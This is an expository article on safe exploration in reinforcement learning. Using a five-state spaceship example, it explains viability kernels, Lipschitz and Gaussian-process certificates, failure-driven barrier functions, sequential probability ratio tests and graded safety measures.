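# Learning which states are unsafe while exploring: viability constraints estimated online

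## Failure, unviable states and the problem of learning them by acting

Safe exploration is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, may receive a reward, and adjusts. In a board game or a simulator, a disastrous trial does no harm because the program resets the board. But a flying robot that hits the ground needs repair, and a passenger's injuries may be permanent. Researchers therefore want agents that avoid failure while they learn as well as afterwards. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to collect samples from terrain it has never crossed. The rover does not know which slopes will tip it over and has to find out by driving, but some of the most informative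 drives are too dangerous to make.

Part of the difficulty would remain even for an agent that knew its world completely, and it helps to take that part first.

### States, actions and failure

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a drone's height, tilt and speed. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The standard model of states and actions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the next state for each state and action (the dynamics), and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The dynamics may determine the next state exactly or give only probabilities. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every state. Researchers usually score a policy by its discounted total reward, in which a reward t steps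 ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Under that score, a crash is just a run with a low total, so nothing is forbidden. To forbid crashes, the designer specifies a failure set, which contains the states that the agent must never enter. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) treat failure as final, so a system that enters the set stays there.

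Forbidding every action whose next state lies in the failure set is not enough, because the agent can still enter a state from which it can no longer avoid failure. Such a state is called unviable. For example, a car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever.

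Whether a step is safe depends on both the state and the action, so most work in this field deals with state-action pairs. The viable set contains the pairs that lead into the viability kernel. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, point out that a policy is safe exactly when it picks a pair in this set from every state in the kernel. Any other pair takes the system out of the kernel, and failure follows in finite time. A pair in the viable set leads to a state in the kernel, where at least one viable pair is again available, so the system can keep avoiding failure indefinitely. When the dynamics are random, the requirement is stricter. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, require that a safe action be available in every next state with nonzero probability, however small.

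These notions come from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, recount that it started as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a system that can move in several directions from each state, written x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)). "Necessity" became the requirement that the state stay inside a permitted region K at all times, x(t) ∈ K. Aubin had economies and living things in mind more than robots. The worked example in Aubin (1982), *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, is a market in which prices must keep consumers from using more goods than exist, and he thought the theory still too young for engineering. The 2011 book applies it to landing aircraft and steering a submarine. The 1982 paper also makes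 a remark that matters for learning, which is that any control will do for the moment well inside the permitted region, and the choice becomes critical only at the boundary.

### A spaceship over the ground

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the definitions with a hovering spaceship that gravity pulls harder near the ground. In a numerical version, the state s runs from 1 (highest) to 5 (a crash), and the action a is a thrust of 0, 1 or 2. The next state is s + g(s) − a, kept between 1 and 5, where the pull g is 1, 1, 2 and 3 in states 1 to 4.

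| State | Pull | Next state, a = 0 | Next state, a = 1 | Next state, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 (crash) | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) |

When the whole table is known, a trimming procedure from *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) finds the kernel. It first removes every pair that crashes immediately, which are (3, 0) and all three pairs of state 4. State 4 now has no actions left, so it cannot belong to the kernel. The procedure then removes every remaining pair that leads to a state without actions. This removes (3, 1), which leads to 4. State 3 keeps one action, full thrust, which holds the ship at 3. Another pass removes nothing, so the procedure stops. The kernel is {1, 2, 3}, and the viable set contains seven of the twelve pairs.

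State 4 is unviable because every thrust setting crashes the ship on the next step, even though it is still in the air. State 3 is viable, but the ship survives there only by firing at full thrust on every step forever. It can never climb back to state 2, because the pull cancels its full thrust. In states 1 and 2, as in Aubin's remark, any action keeps the ship in a viable state.

State 3 passes the viability test, but it is not safe under every definition. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) count a state as safe only if the agent can also return from it to the region it already considers safe, and an agent that started from {1, 2} could not return from state 3. Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands". An agent on one comes to no harm but cannot leave, perhaps with most of its environment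 unexplored. Results in this field use different definitions, and this can change the set of states an algorithm is guaranteed to find.

How much of a system is unviable varies widely. In the models of running that Heim and Spröwitz study, a point mass bouncing on a springy leg, nearly every state-action pair that does not fail at once is viable. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, tuned a continuous version of the spaceship to make the unviable region large. The pull at position s is 0.1 + tanh(0.75s), the thrust goes up to 0.5, and the ground is at s = 2. Full thrust balances the pull at about s = 0.56. Below that point the ship sinks even at full thrust, so roughly 70 per cent of the distance from 0 to the ground consists of states that have not failed but cannot avoid failure.

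The computation needed for trimming grows quickly with the number of variables. Heim and Spröwitz used a grid of 800 by 800 state-action pairs for a system with one state variable and one action variable, and each further variable multiplies the size of the grid again. More important here, trimming needs the table, which an exploring agent does not have.

### What the agent knows and what it observes

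An agent learning online has to estimate the viable set from data that its own actions produce. It needs some prior knowledge to guarantee that its first action is safe, because without it every available action is fatal in some possible world that the agent can't rule out. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for a simple linear system with two unknown coefficients. Nearly everyone who wants a safety guarantee accepts the point in some form and adds an assumption to get around it.

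The most common assumption is a safe starting region, a few states or state-action pairs that the designer declares safe. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) instead assumes a baseline policy that already meets the safety limit with some margin. A starting region is not enough by itself. Turchetta and colleagues note that if safety can change arbitrarily from one state to the next, the agent can learn nothing about a state from its neighbour. A starting region therefore needs a second assumption, smoothness, which means that similar states are similarly safe or that similar actions have similar effects.

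The settings also differ in what they leave unknown. The rover of Murali and colleagues knows its dynamics, so it can predict which square it will reach, but not whether that square is safe. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) assumes the reverse, that the agent has a safe region to return to but does not know where an untried action leads. The agent of Roderick and colleagues knows which state-action pairs do immediate harm, but has to learn the transition probabilities, and with them which harmless-looking pairs lead to harm later. Heim and colleagues assume the least, since both the dynamics and the failure set are unknown. As a result, they give no guarantee until the learning has converged.

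What the agent observes after each step matters as much. In the simplest case, it sees only the next state and whether it has failed. It then can't distinguish an unviable state from any other on arrival, and its only hard evidence comes from crashes. In other cases, each visit also returns a graded safety reading, usually noisy, such as the steepness of the ground under a rover, and the agent must keep that reading on the safe side of a threshold. Graded readings warn the agent before it fails. But a designer has to choose what to measure, and Heim and colleagues object that the chosen quantity is usually only an indirect sign of what causes failure, so designers set the threshold more cautiously than they need to. The objection is fair. If the reading is the spaceship's height above the ground, the obvious threshold of "above zero" is wrong because it allows state 4. Choosing the right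 threshold requires knowing the pull and the thrust, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

### Two extreme rules for unfamiliar states

Suppose the agent treats every pair as safe until experience proves it unsafe. If it gets a new spaceship after each crash and tries everything, it will crash exactly four times, once by coasting in state 3 and three times in state 4, because it can't prove state 4 unviable until it has tried every action there. Only then can it label (3, 1) unsafe, since that pair never itself ended in a crash. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) makes the general point that an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. An agent that starts out optimistic and samples without limit does eventually learn which pairs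 are unsafe, and in a simulator the four crashes do no damage.

The opposite rule treats every pair as unsafe until experience proves it safe. Suppose experience has shown only that full thrust in state 1 keeps the ship in state 1. The ship then never tries any other pair, so it never gets the evidence that would show another pair to be safe. It stays in state 1 at full thrust forever, and six viable pairs go unused. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems, repeating known transitions never enlarges the region the agent can certify as safe.

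An agent between these extremes does not have to classify every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Massiani and colleagues consider an agent that has a preferred policy and departs from it only as far as safety demands. The constraint it learns must allow the best safe action and exclude any unsafe actions the agent would otherwise prefer to it. They call these unsafe pairs the critical set. For a spaceship that prefers to coast, the critical set is (3, 0) and (3, 1), and the ship never has to consider the three pairs in state 4. For one that prefers full thrust, the critical set is empty, so the ship has nothing to learn.

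Even so, the agent has to judge some state-action pairs safe or unsafe without trying them, which it can do only if its experience with familiar pairs tells it something about unfamiliar ones. Roderick and colleagues compare this to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. If both ropes respond to a step in the same way, the walker can learn as much about balance on the low rope as on the high one, without the risk. But the walker has to know beforehand that the ropes are alike, because practice on the low one cannot establish that.

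### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function g has Lipschitz constant L, its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points.

Suppose the spaceship's controller has the formula for the ship's motion but not the pull, and has measured a pull of 1 in state 2. It also has the bound L = 1, meaning that the pull changes by at most 1 from one state to the next. The pull in state 3 is then at most 2, so full thrust there leads at worst to state 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. This certifies a way of surviving in state 3 before the ship has ever gone there. In state 4 the pull could be as high as 3 and full thrust could lead to state 5, so state 4 stays off limits. Thrust 1 in state 3 is not certified either, because it might lead to state 4. The controller has found the exact kernel without a crash.

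The certificates are reliable only if the constant L is large enough. If the designer had set L = 2, the pull in state 3 could be 3 and full thrust might not hold the ship, so it would stay in states 1 and 2 and give up some territory. If the designer had set L = 0, which means constant gravity, the ship would have wrongly certified thrust 1 in state 3, dropped to state 4, and learned its mistake there. Bıyık and colleagues remark that too large a constant makes their method less efficient but leaves its assumption true. If the constant is too small, the agent may get no sign that its certificates are unreliable until it is in an unviable state.

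### Confidence bounds

The spaceship's measurements were exact, but real measurements contain noise. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit that holds with a stated probability given the data so far.

Suppose a rover needs a safety value of at least 4, and each reading has noise with standard deviation 1. Four readings at one spot average 5. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5, so the 95 per cent interval is 5 ± 0.98, or about 4.0 to 6.0. The lower end is just above 4, so the spot joins the pessimistic safe set, the states certified as safe in the worst case the data allow. With a single reading of 5, the interval would run from about 3.0 to 7.0. The spot might be safe, but the rover could not certify it, so it would belong to the optimistic safe set. If four readings averaged 2.5, the whole interval would lie below 4 and the rover could rule the spot out.

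With a 95 per cent interval at each of 100 spots, about five intervals will miss the true value, and one miss may be enough to lose the rover. A simple fix is to divide the permitted error equally among the spots, allowing 0.05/100 for each. The interval then widens from 1.96 to about 3.48 standard deviations, and the rover needs 13 readings averaging 5 instead of four. An exploring agent also looks at its data after every step, so its bounds have to hold across time steps too. The bounds that Murali and colleagues derive hold for all states and all time steps at once.

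### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point, including unmeasured ones, and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Its main component is a kernel (unrelated to the viability kernel), a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The model follows the data near measurements and returns to its initial estimate and uncertainty far from them.

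Let the starting guess be 0 everywhere with variance 1, let the safety threshold also be 0, and let each reading have noise of variance 0.25. The agent takes one reading at its home state and gets 2. For another state whose value has covariance k with the value at home, the formulas that Turchetta and colleagues use reduce to

- estimate = k × 2 / (1 + 0.25)
- variance = 1 − k² / (1 + 0.25)

At home k is 1, so the estimate is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, is 0.71, well above the threshold. For a neighbour with k = 0.8, the estimate is 1.28 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so the lower bound is −0.12, just below the threshold. For a distant state with k = 0.1, the estimate is 0.16, the uncertainty is almost unchanged, and the lower bound is −1.83.

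Now the agent stays where it is and takes a second reading, which is again 2. Averaging the two readings halves the noise variance to 0.125. The neighbour's estimate rises to 1.42, its standard deviation falls to 0.66, and its lower bound is now +0.11. The agent has certified a state it has never visited by measuring its current state. Repeating this outward is the basic way to expand a safe region.

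The drawback of a Gaussian process is that it needs a kernel, which serves the same purpose as the constant L in the spaceship example. The kernel determines how far from a measured point the measurement is still informative, and the designer usually chooses it. Heim and colleagues applied a Gaussian process to a model of running whose viable set has one abrupt edge. The learner found the smooth edges with few or no failures, but along the abrupt edge, where the smoothness assumption was false, it failed repeatedly before it learned the boundary correctly.

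## Learning the boundary from failures alone

An agent that can tolerate failures can learn without a smoothness assumption by treating every action as allowed at first and ruling out those that prove harmful. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, worked out how many unsafe actions this takes. Their agent is given no safe starting region or model of the dynamics. Its only safety feedback after each action is a single bit, the damage signal, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise.

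Exposure is one measure of how safely an agent learns. It counts the unsafe actions the agent takes while learning, whether or not harm follows. An unsafe action with a 2 per cent chance of harm adds one to the count even if no harm occurs.

### Single choices

The simplest case has no states. The agent repeatedly picks one action from a fixed set, and each action does harm with a fixed probability m that the agent does not know. Suppose the designer tolerates no risk, so any action with m above 0 is unsafe. The agent picks at random among the actions still allowed and removes an action the first time it does harm. It never removes a safe action, because a safe action never does harm.

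If an unsafe action does harm with probability m on each try, the agent tries it 1/m times on average before ruling it out, counting the try that does harm. That is two tries for an action with m = 0.5, ten for m = 0.1, and 50 for m = 0.02. If these three are the only unsafe actions, the expected number of unsafe tries never exceeds 62, however long the agent runs, and the action with m = 0.02 accounts for 50 of them. The agent suffers only three harms, one from each action.

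The agent also spends rounds on safe actions. Suppose there are ten actions, three of them unsafe, with m = 0.02. At first the agent picks an unsafe action in three of every ten rounds on average, and one such pick in 50 does harm, so the first discovery takes about 50 × 10/3 ≈ 167 rounds. With that action ruled out, the second discovery takes 50 × 9/2 = 225 rounds on average, and the third takes 50 × 8 = 400. Finding all three takes about 792 rounds on average, and the agent picks an unsafe action in 150 of them.

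Learning which action gives the most reward is harder than learning which actions are unsafe, because a single harm is enough to show that an action is unsafe. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best allowed policy, grows without limit in this setting because the agent has to keep checking whether an action that looks worse really is worse.

The agent will eventually rule out every unsafe action, but it cannot detect when it has done so. An action with m = 0.02 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 150 tries without harm, and one with m = 0.0001 has a more than 98 per cent chance. Unless the designer knows a lower limit on m, nobody can say by when the remaining actions will all be safe.

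### Tolerating a small risk

If every action carries some risk, an agent that rules out an action after a single harm will eventually rule out all of them. The designer may then prefer to tolerate a risk of, say, 0.1, so that one harm is no longer enough to rule out an action. For this case, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

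The designer sets a tolerated risk, a slack and an error rate. With a tolerated risk of 0.1 and a slack of 0.05, the agent compares two hypotheses about each action, that its risk is 0.1 and that its risk is 0.05. The action's score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results so far are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Each harm adds log(0.1/0.05) = 0.693 to the score. Each harmless try subtracts log(0.95/0.9) = 0.054, so it takes about 13 harmless tries to cancel one harm. With an error rate of 0.05, the agent rules out the action when the score reaches log(1/0.05) = 3.00, so an action that causes harm on every try is ruled out after five tries.

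Wald's original test also has a lower threshold, at which the tester accepts the item and stops. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada removed this threshold, so their agent keeps using an action without ever declaring it safe.

The threshold limits the number of good actions the agent discards. Any run of results that reaches it is at least 20 times as probable at a risk of 0.1 as at a risk of 0.05. All such runs together have a probability of at most 1 at a risk of 0.1, so at most 1/20 at a risk of 0.05. The agent therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever discarding an action with a risk of 0.05 or less, even though it checks the score after every try.

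For an action with a risk just above 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207 per try on average. This figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two probabilities. The bound that Castellano and colleagues give for the expected number of tries is

1 + log(1/error rate) / divergence = 1 + 3.00/0.0207 ≈ 146.

That is slightly too low, because the proof treats the last try as an average one. The try that lifts the score over the threshold is always harmful and adds the full 0.693. Allowing for this gives (3.00 + 0.693)/0.0207, or about 179. The main conclusion, that the expected number is finite and depends only on the three numbers the designer chose, still holds. But a borderline action with a risk of 0.1 causes about 15 harms over 146 tries. Riskier actions are ruled out sooner, after fewer than 40 tries on average for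 one with a risk of 0.2.

A designer who wants to lose fewer good actions has to accept more exposure. Cutting the error rate from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the published bound from 146 to 224. Cutting the slack from 0.05 to 0.02 raises it to about 1,180, because a risk of 0.1 is much harder to tell from 0.08 than from 0.05. But a larger slack weakens the guarantee. At 0.05, it doesn't cover actions with a risk between 0.05 and 0.1, even though the designer considers them acceptable. The score drifts upwards for any risk above about 0.072, so the agent will eventually discard those above that level.

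Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 actions with risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and a tolerated risk of 0.1, averaging 16 runs at each setting. About half of the actions were unsafe, and at a slack of 0.05 another quarter fell in the range with no guarantee. Larger slacks and error rates reduced exposure but discarded more safe actions, as the formulas predict. In a similar simulation, they found that most unsafe machines were eliminated well before the bound, because most were riskier than borderline.

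### Sequences of actions

When actions also change the state, a state-action pair can be unsafe without causing immediate harm. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) handle this with a barrier function B(s, a). It is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid harm after action a in state s, and minus infinity if every policy carries some chance of harm. When harm means entering the failure set, the pairs with value 0 form the viable set.

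The barrier function satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a pair through the values available one step later:

B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max B(s′, a′) ]

Here D is the damage signal, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The logarithm is 0 when there is no damage and minus infinity when there is. A state-action pair therefore has the value minus infinity if it may cause damage immediately or may lead to a state where every action has that value. Any positive probability of minus infinity makes the whole average minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million chance of a crash counts the same as a certain crash.

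The agent does not know the probabilities, so it uses what it observes instead. It starts with B = 0 everywhere and, after each transition, applies the update

new B(s, a) = old B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where d is the damage signal it has just received. A viable pair never does harm and always leads to a state that still has a viable pair, so the agent never strikes one out. The reasoning relies on a perfect damage signal. Values can fall and never recover, so one false alarm removes a pair permanently.

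In the five-state spaceship, the five unsafe pairs are (3, 0), (3, 1) and all three pairs of state 4. Suppose the agent can set the ship in any state and try any action there. One possible run, leaving out tries of viable pairs, goes like this:

| Pair tried | Result | Pair struck out |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | crash | (3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | state 4 | none |
| (4, 0) | crash | (4, 0) |
| (4, 1) | crash | (4, 1) |
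| (3, 1) | state 4 | none |
| (4, 2) | crash | (4, 2) |
| (3, 1) | state 4 | (3, 1) |

The agent learns nothing from its first two tries of (3, 1), because some action in state 4 still has the value 0. As before, the ship crashes four times whatever order the agent tries the pairs in, but the exposure depends on the order. If the agent leaves (3, 1) until last, it takes five unsafe actions. If it picks at random among the pairs still allowed, it takes about seven on average.

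### Delayed harm

The agent learns the boundary backwards from the crash, so it takes longer to recognise the cause of harm that is delayed longer. Castellano and colleagues measure this delay by the lag L, the number of layers into which the doomed states can be sorted. The first layer contains the states in which every action risks immediate damage. Each further layer contains the remaining states in which every action risks a move into an earlier layer. When no more states qualify, the rest are safe. The spaceship has L = 1, because state 4 forms the first layer and in state 3 full thrust avoids any risk of entering state 4, so there is no second layer.

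Suppose that every transition that can happen at all has a probability of at least ρ. If the agent can sample any pair it likes, the expected number of tries until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × (number of pairs / ρ) × log(number of pairs + 1).

The spaceship has 12 pairs in the air and no randomness, so ρ = 1 and the bound is 2 × 12 × 2.56 ≈ 62 tries. The exact average is about 28. Exposure cannot exceed the total number of tries, so 62 also bounds expected exposure, though very loosely, since the agent takes only about seven unsafe actions.

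Castellano and colleagues compare this with the number of samples needed to learn a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, learning the barrier takes (L + 1)/ρ samples per pair and learning the policy takes 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). With L = 1, ρ = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 samples for the barrier and 100,000 for the policy. They conclude that learning what is safe is much easier than learning what is best, which is true when dangers are reasonably common. If the rarest dangerous transition has a probability of one in a million, the barrier takes two million samples per pair, more than the policy.

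### Keeping safety apart from reward

If harm counts as a reward of minus infinity, the value of a state-action pair splits exactly into an ordinary reward value plus the barrier B(s, a). Where B is 0, the reward value is unchanged, and where B is minus infinity, no reward can offset it. The agent can therefore learn safety and reward separately from the same experience, and a barrier learned for one task remains valid for another in the same environment. The designer also doesn't have to choose a finite penalty large enough to outweigh any reward from an unsafe action.

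Castellano and colleagues first combined the barrier with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward obtainable after each state-action pair. They trained 1,000 copies each of the barrier agent and an ordinary Q-learning agent in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as harm and the shortest route ran through a narrow corridor. Both learned to reach the goal at a similar speed. The barrier agents' collisions levelled off, while the ordinary agents kept hitting walls. But the ordinary agents acted randomly on 10 per cent of steps, sometimes choosing actions they had already valued at minus infinity. Barring them from those actions would have removed much of the difference.

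Castellano and colleagues later used a robot moving at half a metre per second in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided position, heading and steering into a grid of 28,224 state-action pairs and let the robot learn a barrier over two million episodes from random starting points. An agent that knew this barrier then learned to drive to a corner and reached it in all 100 test runs. Ordinary Q-learning, with a penalty of 100 for a collision, reached the corner in 49 of 100 test runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. The comparison shows how much a barrier helps an agent that already has one, but learning the barrier took 40 times as many episodes as the longer Q-learning run. The barrier agent also left a wider gap around the obstacle than it needed. A coarse grid would have this effect because one collision from anywhere in a cell rules out the action for the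 whole cell.

### From a table to a neural network

A table with an entry for every state-action pair soon becomes too large. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a neural network that labels each pair 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. However, the Bellman equation has several solutions, including one that labels every pair unsafe. This solution satisfies the equation because every pair then leads to a state with no safe action, which is consistent with labeling the pair unsafe.

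There can be other solutions. In the spaceship example, labelling both states 3 and 4 unsafe is also consistent. If state 3 is labelled unsafe, full thrust there counts as unsafe because it leads back to state 3, so state 3 has no safe action. Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution except the all-unsafe one describes a region in which the agent can stay safe forever and which it cannot enter from outside. The spaceship solution {1, 2} fits this description, although it leaves out state 3, which is viable.

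A table that starts at 0 never ends up labeling every state-action pair unsafe, because it labels a pair unsafe only when there is evidence that it is. A network can end up doing so, because each update changes its labels for many pairs at once. To prevent this, the designers train the network on a few pairs that they know to be safe. The method then requires some prior knowledge of safety, which removes part of its original appeal.

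The network was tested on a pendulum that had to avoid falling past the horizontal, with five levels of torque and known-safe state-action pairs near the upright position. Over five training runs, the network failed less often than an established method that also received the pendulum's distance from failure. After training, the established method matched the network's safety only with strict thresholds that left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

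Later work has applied learning from a single failure bit to much larger simulated bodies. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) compares Safe-CRL with an earlier method, Scaling-CRL, on 12 tasks, including several with a humanoid. On all 12, Safe-CRL survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal, though the gain in time at the goal was modest on three. The networks that chose and evaluated its actions had 64 layers, and the safety component added only about 4 per cent to the number of parameters.

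### What the failures cost

All of these agents must survive their failures or be replaced. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers cases where such events are unacceptable because the harm is irreparable, such as a fatal car crash. Its agent may decline to act, and has to decide when to do so. An agent that starts by allowing every action has no reason to decline one until it has already done harm.

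*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) deals with damage that the agent can absorb in limited amounts. Each run has a budget, say five units of damage, and the agent learns the smallest remaining budget with which each state-action pair is safe. It has to track its remaining budget because an action that is acceptable with two units left may be forbidden with none. To learn these budgets, the agent needs to know which transitions can happen but not how often. For four states, three actions and ρ = 0.02, the bound is 378 samples of every pair to be 95 per cent sure of having seen every possible transition. Unlike the barrier learner, this agent keeps sampling a pair after it does harm, so a pair that always causes damage would cause it 378 times.

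The assumption that any state-action pair can be sampled at will is also demanding. A simulator can place a spaceship in state 4 as often as the designer likes, but a real ship can only get there through (3, 1). It must therefore take (3, 1) three times to try the three actions in state 4, and a fourth time to learn that (3, 1) is unsafe. With one try of (3, 0), that makes at least eight unsafe actions instead of five. Castellano and colleagues end an episode and count it as a failure as soon as the agent reaches a state with no allowed action left, without waiting for the damage. This avoids the last crash in simulation, but a real ship in state 4 would still crash, bringing its total to five.

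Lag makes the difference larger. Suppose there were ten doomed levels instead of one, and every thrust setting dropped the ship to the next level down. An agent that could sample any state at will would still crash only four times, because it could find the upper levels unsafe by trying single steps. A flying ship that applied the update only to fresh transitions would rule out one state-action pair per fall and crash 32 times before it learned the whole boundary. The ship can avoid most of these crashes by recording its transitions. In three falls it can try all three actions on every level, and it can then apply the update repeatedly to the stored transitions, much as Castellano and colleagues relabel stored data until the labels agree. It then crashes only four times in total, the fewest possible for an agent that learns only from failures.

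## Graded estimates of how safe an action is

An agent that learns only from failures cannot tell a secure state from a precarious one. In the five-state spaceship example, coasting in state 2 drops the ship into state 3, where only full thrust is viable. Full thrust in state 2 lifts it to state 1, where every action is viable. The barrier function gives both state-action pairs the value 0, because both are viable. Heim and colleagues replace this yes-or-no label with a number that falls as the ship's state becomes more precarious.

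### Counting the actions that are left

The safety measure Λ(s) is the size of the set of viable actions in state s, meaning those that still avoid failure. If the actions are discrete, the measure is the number of viable ones. If the action can vary continuously, like a thrust anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the measure is the length of the viable range. In the five-state spaceship example, all three thrust settings are viable in states 1 and 2, one is viable in state 3 and none in state 4, so the measure is 3, 3, 1 and 0. When the measure is low, the agent has to act precisely because few actions avoid failure.

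To choose an action, the agent needs a value for each state-action pair. Heim and colleagues set this value to the measure of the next state, s′, so Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′).

| State | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs with values above 0 make up the viable set. The same threshold works in any deterministic system, because a state is viable exactly when it has at least one viable action. A designer therefore doesn't have to work out the right threshold, as they would for a reading such as height or slope, but can still choose a higher one to add a margin. Five pairs in the table have values above 2, and a ship that keeps to them never enters state 3, where a single wrong thrust would make failure unavoidable.

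Heim and colleagues state that an agent above such a level can always stay above it, which is true of the spaceship but not of every system. The measure counts viable actions regardless of where they lead. A state might have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one, so the agent would have to drop below the level on its next step. Even in the spaceship, states 1 and 2 both score 3, although coasting for two steps crashes a ship from state 2 but not from state 1.

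Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped devise the measure, now call it short-sighted for this reason in *Viability of Future Actions*. They propose adding up entropy over all future steps instead. Entropy measures how varied a random choice is. For an even choice among n actions it is ln n, so a state with one viable action contributes ln 1 = 0. With γ = 0.9, the most that a safe ship can collect is about 9.8 from state 1, 9.3 from state 2 and 0 from state 3, which puts the three states in the right order. Finding these totals requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas the count can be read off the viable set.

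The 2025 paper also has some evidence that keeping options open protects an agent from disturbances. A simulated pendulum was trained with different weights on entropy to lean towards an angle it could not hold, and its torque was then disturbed at random by up to half the maximum. The pendulum avoided failure in 16 per cent of trials with a weight of 0.1 and in all trials with a weight of 0.5, but at the higher weight it leaned less far and so earned less reward.

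### Why the updates should be optimistic

The agent cannot measure Λ directly. It observes only the next state and whether the ship has crashed, so it must build its estimate of Λ from its earlier estimates. After each step, it records a value for the state-action pair it just tried. This value is 0 if the ship crashed, and otherwise the number of actions in the new state that the agent currently estimates to be viable.

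If the agent starts by assuming that every action is viable and keeps trying every state-action pair, zeros spread backwards from the crashes, much as unsafe labels did in the barrier function. Heim and colleagues prove that the estimate then reaches 0 for every unviable pair in any finite deterministic system. The proof relies on the fact that an unviable state cannot lie on a loop, because an agent could follow the loop forever without failing. Every run from an unviable state therefore fails within a limited number of steps, and the zeros need to spread back only that many steps. Viable pairs never fall to 0 after an optimistic start, so all the counts are correct once the unviable pairs have reached 0.

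An agent that starts out pessimistic may never correct a mistaken estimate that state 3 is unviable, because the mistake reinforces itself, as it could in the neural-network version of the barrier. The ship could hover there safely at full thrust for a thousand steps and record 0 every time, because the only evidence about this state-action pair is the agent's own estimate of it. An agent that wrongly rates (3, 1) as safe will correct the mistake, because sooner or later it will crash from state 4.

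Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same asymmetry in a method that learns from recorded data without exploring. Their method starts with all the states that have not failed and removes some in each round. A state kept by mistake can still be removed later, but a state removed by mistake never returns, and its absence can cause the removal of states that lead to it. To protect against wrongful removal, they keep a state in the set of states that can survive k steps if a recorded run continued from it for k steps without a violation. Under this rule, a thousand steps of hovering would be evidence for keeping state 3.

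### Why the actions should be cautious

The agent should be optimistic when it updates the estimate but not when it flies the ship, because acting on optimism would lead it to try every action, including those that crash the ship. Heim and colleagues therefore apply two thresholds to the same estimate, a lenient one for updates and a strict one for choosing actions.

The estimate is a Gaussian process over state-action pairs, which gives each pair an expected value of Λ_Q and an uncertainty. Λ_Q is an amount of action, so it cannot be negative, but a Gaussian process can still put some probability on negative values. The algorithm treats this as the probability that the pair is unviable. The optimistic set contains the pairs whose value is above 0 with a probability greater than γ_opt. The cautious set contains the pairs whose value is above a margin λ_caut with a probability greater than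 γ_caut. If γ_caut is at least γ_opt and the margin is not negative, every pair in the cautious set is also in the optimistic set.

Each step of the algorithm then goes as follows.

1. Work out both sets from the current Gaussian process.
2. List the actions in the present state that belong to the cautious set. Take the one with the greatest uncertainty.
3. If there are none, take the action most likely to belong to the cautious set.
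4. If the agent fails, record 0 for the pair and restart from a random state in the cautious set.
5. If it survives, measure how much action the optimistic set allows in the new state, and record that amount for the pair.
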